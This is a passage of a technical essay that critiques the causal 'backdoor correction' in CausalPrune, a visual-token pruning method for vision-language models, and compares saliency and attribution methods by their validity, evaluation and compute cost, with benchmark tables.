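CausalPrune applies causal language to models that process both images and text. These models divide an image into hundreds or thousands of visual tokens, and deleting the unimportant ones saves computation. Zheng and colleagues give the example of asking "What color is the car?" about an image of a red car on a beach. They argue that existing methods may keep the beach tokens because cars and beaches often appeared together in training.

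They define a visual token's importance as the change in the model's output between its actual value and a mask. That is an ordinary ablation effect. To avoid a separate run for every token, they use a gradient score g, the size of the gradient multiplied element by element by the embedding. They then subtract what they call a backdoor correction:

corrected score(vᵢ) = g(vᵢ) − Σⱼ γᵢⱼ g(tⱼ)

γᵢⱼ = Cov(vᵢ, tⱼ) / Var(tⱼ)

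Here vᵢ is a visual token and tⱼ is a question token. The coefficient γᵢⱼ measures how strongly their representations vary together across 128 calibration examples.

The gradient is not confounded once the image and question are fixed, though Zheng and colleagues justify the subtraction by saying that it still is. For a fixed image and question, the model's computation determines the gradient, which is the effect of a small change to one token with all the others held constant. It does not depend on how often tokens occur together in other inputs.

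The correction can make accurate scores wrong. In a small model with output 0.5v₁ + 0.2v₂ + t, all three inputs are 1 and are masked by setting them to 0. The true effects of the visual tokens are 0.5 and 0.2, and the gradient scores match them exactly. If v₁ has a coefficient of 0.8 with the text in the calibration data and v₂ has a coefficient of zero, the corrected scores are 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and 0.2, so the program would delete the more important token. If a third visual token that the model ignores had a coefficient of −0.8, it would get the highest score, 0.8. Different calibration data would give different scores for the same model and input.

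The choice of text as the adjustment set has a separate problem. The confounding path in the paper's graph runs from one visual token back to the image and then through another visual token to the output:

vᵢ ← image → vₖ → output

The question is not on this path, so conditioning on it can't block the path. The text's independence from the image is a reason it could not block the path, although the paper's proof uses that independence to conclude that it does. The other visual tokens would block the path, as in Janzing and colleagues' argument for interventional replacement, and the gradient already holds them fixed.

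Even a valid backdoor formula would give the wrong quantity here, because it averages the token's effect over all questions. A program that selects what to delete needs the effect for the question the user asked. For example, the beach matters if the user asks where the car is.

If training has led the model to use the beach when it names the car's colour, the beach affects the answer. Reducing this influence might improve accuracy, as with the biases that Causal Prompting is meant to remove, but subtracting it from an attribution score would hide a real cause.

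CausalPrune nevertheless works well as a pruning method. With 128 of 1,296 visual tokens left, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 88.8% of its original performance, compared with 85.2% for the best competing method. In a test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, average performance was 63.2 with the correction and 62.5 without it. The gain is small and might have another explanation, such as the subtraction favouring visual tokens with information that isn't in the question. Shuffling the coefficients among the visual tokens would show whether their particular values matter.

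### What an evaluation can establish

Most evaluations of saliency delete the highest-scoring tokens and measure how far the probability of the output falls. As in the tests of ContextCite, this favours scores that resemble ablation effects. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* explicitly defines influence as the effect of removal and uses ablations both to train AT2 and to evaluate it.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, scores from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity can be no better than random guessing for some tasks, including predicting how the output responds to small changes in an input. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy both properties. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores.

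A score that satisfies completeness doesn't show whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. Suppose two models each take a single input x, and both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 0.5 at the actual input x = 1. The first model's output rises steadily, while the second's rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and then falls. Completeness requires a score of 0.5 in both cases, but increasing x slightly from 1 would raise the first output and lower the second.

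These methods still have some uses despite the theorem. The score of 0.5 correctly gives the effect of moving from the baseline to the input, and an ordinary gradient, which is not complete, would differ between the two models. But an analyst has to decide what to predict before choosing a score, and it may then be simpler to run the model on the relevant inputs than to interpret an attribution.

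### Cost and when a cheap score is enough

The table shows roughly how much computation it takes to explain one output when the prompt is divided into n tokens or passages. A backward pass is the computation that produces gradients.

| Method | Cost per output |
|---|---|
| Average attention | No extra pass if the program saved the weights |
| AT2 | Less than half a forward pass, after about 64,000 forward passes for training |
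| Gradient | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 forward passes |
| Removing each part once | n + 1 forward passes |
| ABO | 50 to 200 forward and backward passes |
| HETA, without approximations | About n + 1 forward passes, plus second-derivative calculations for each token |

Training AT2 takes as much compute as running ContextCite with 32 ablations on 2,000 outputs, so it is worthwhile for a company that analyses every reply but not for someone investigating a single error. For a document of 50 sentences, removing each sentence once takes no more compute than the shortest ABO run, and the results are easier to interpret. CausalPrune needs a forward and a backward pass over all the visual tokens before it can delete any, which reduces the compute saved by pruning.

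How good a saliency score needs to be depends on what it is used to decide. Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and had Qwen3-14B answer questions about what remained. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | 50% of tokens deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 45.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| GradNorm | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 |
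| AT2 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| ABO | 81.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 |

A simple gradient was almost as good as the best method for removing half of the text, but much worse for finding the most important 5%. A score that takes little compute is often enough for pruning, since the developer can measure accuracy afterwards to check whether anything important was removed.

A saliency score can also be used to shortlist passages for testing. The practitioner with the false summary could use AT2 or a gradient to select ten passages of the source document, then delete them one at a time and generate several new summaries after each deletion. To check whether the shortlist leaves out a cause, they could delete all ten passages together. If the model still makes the false statement about as often, either the shortlist leaves out a relevant passage or the statement doesn't depend on the document.
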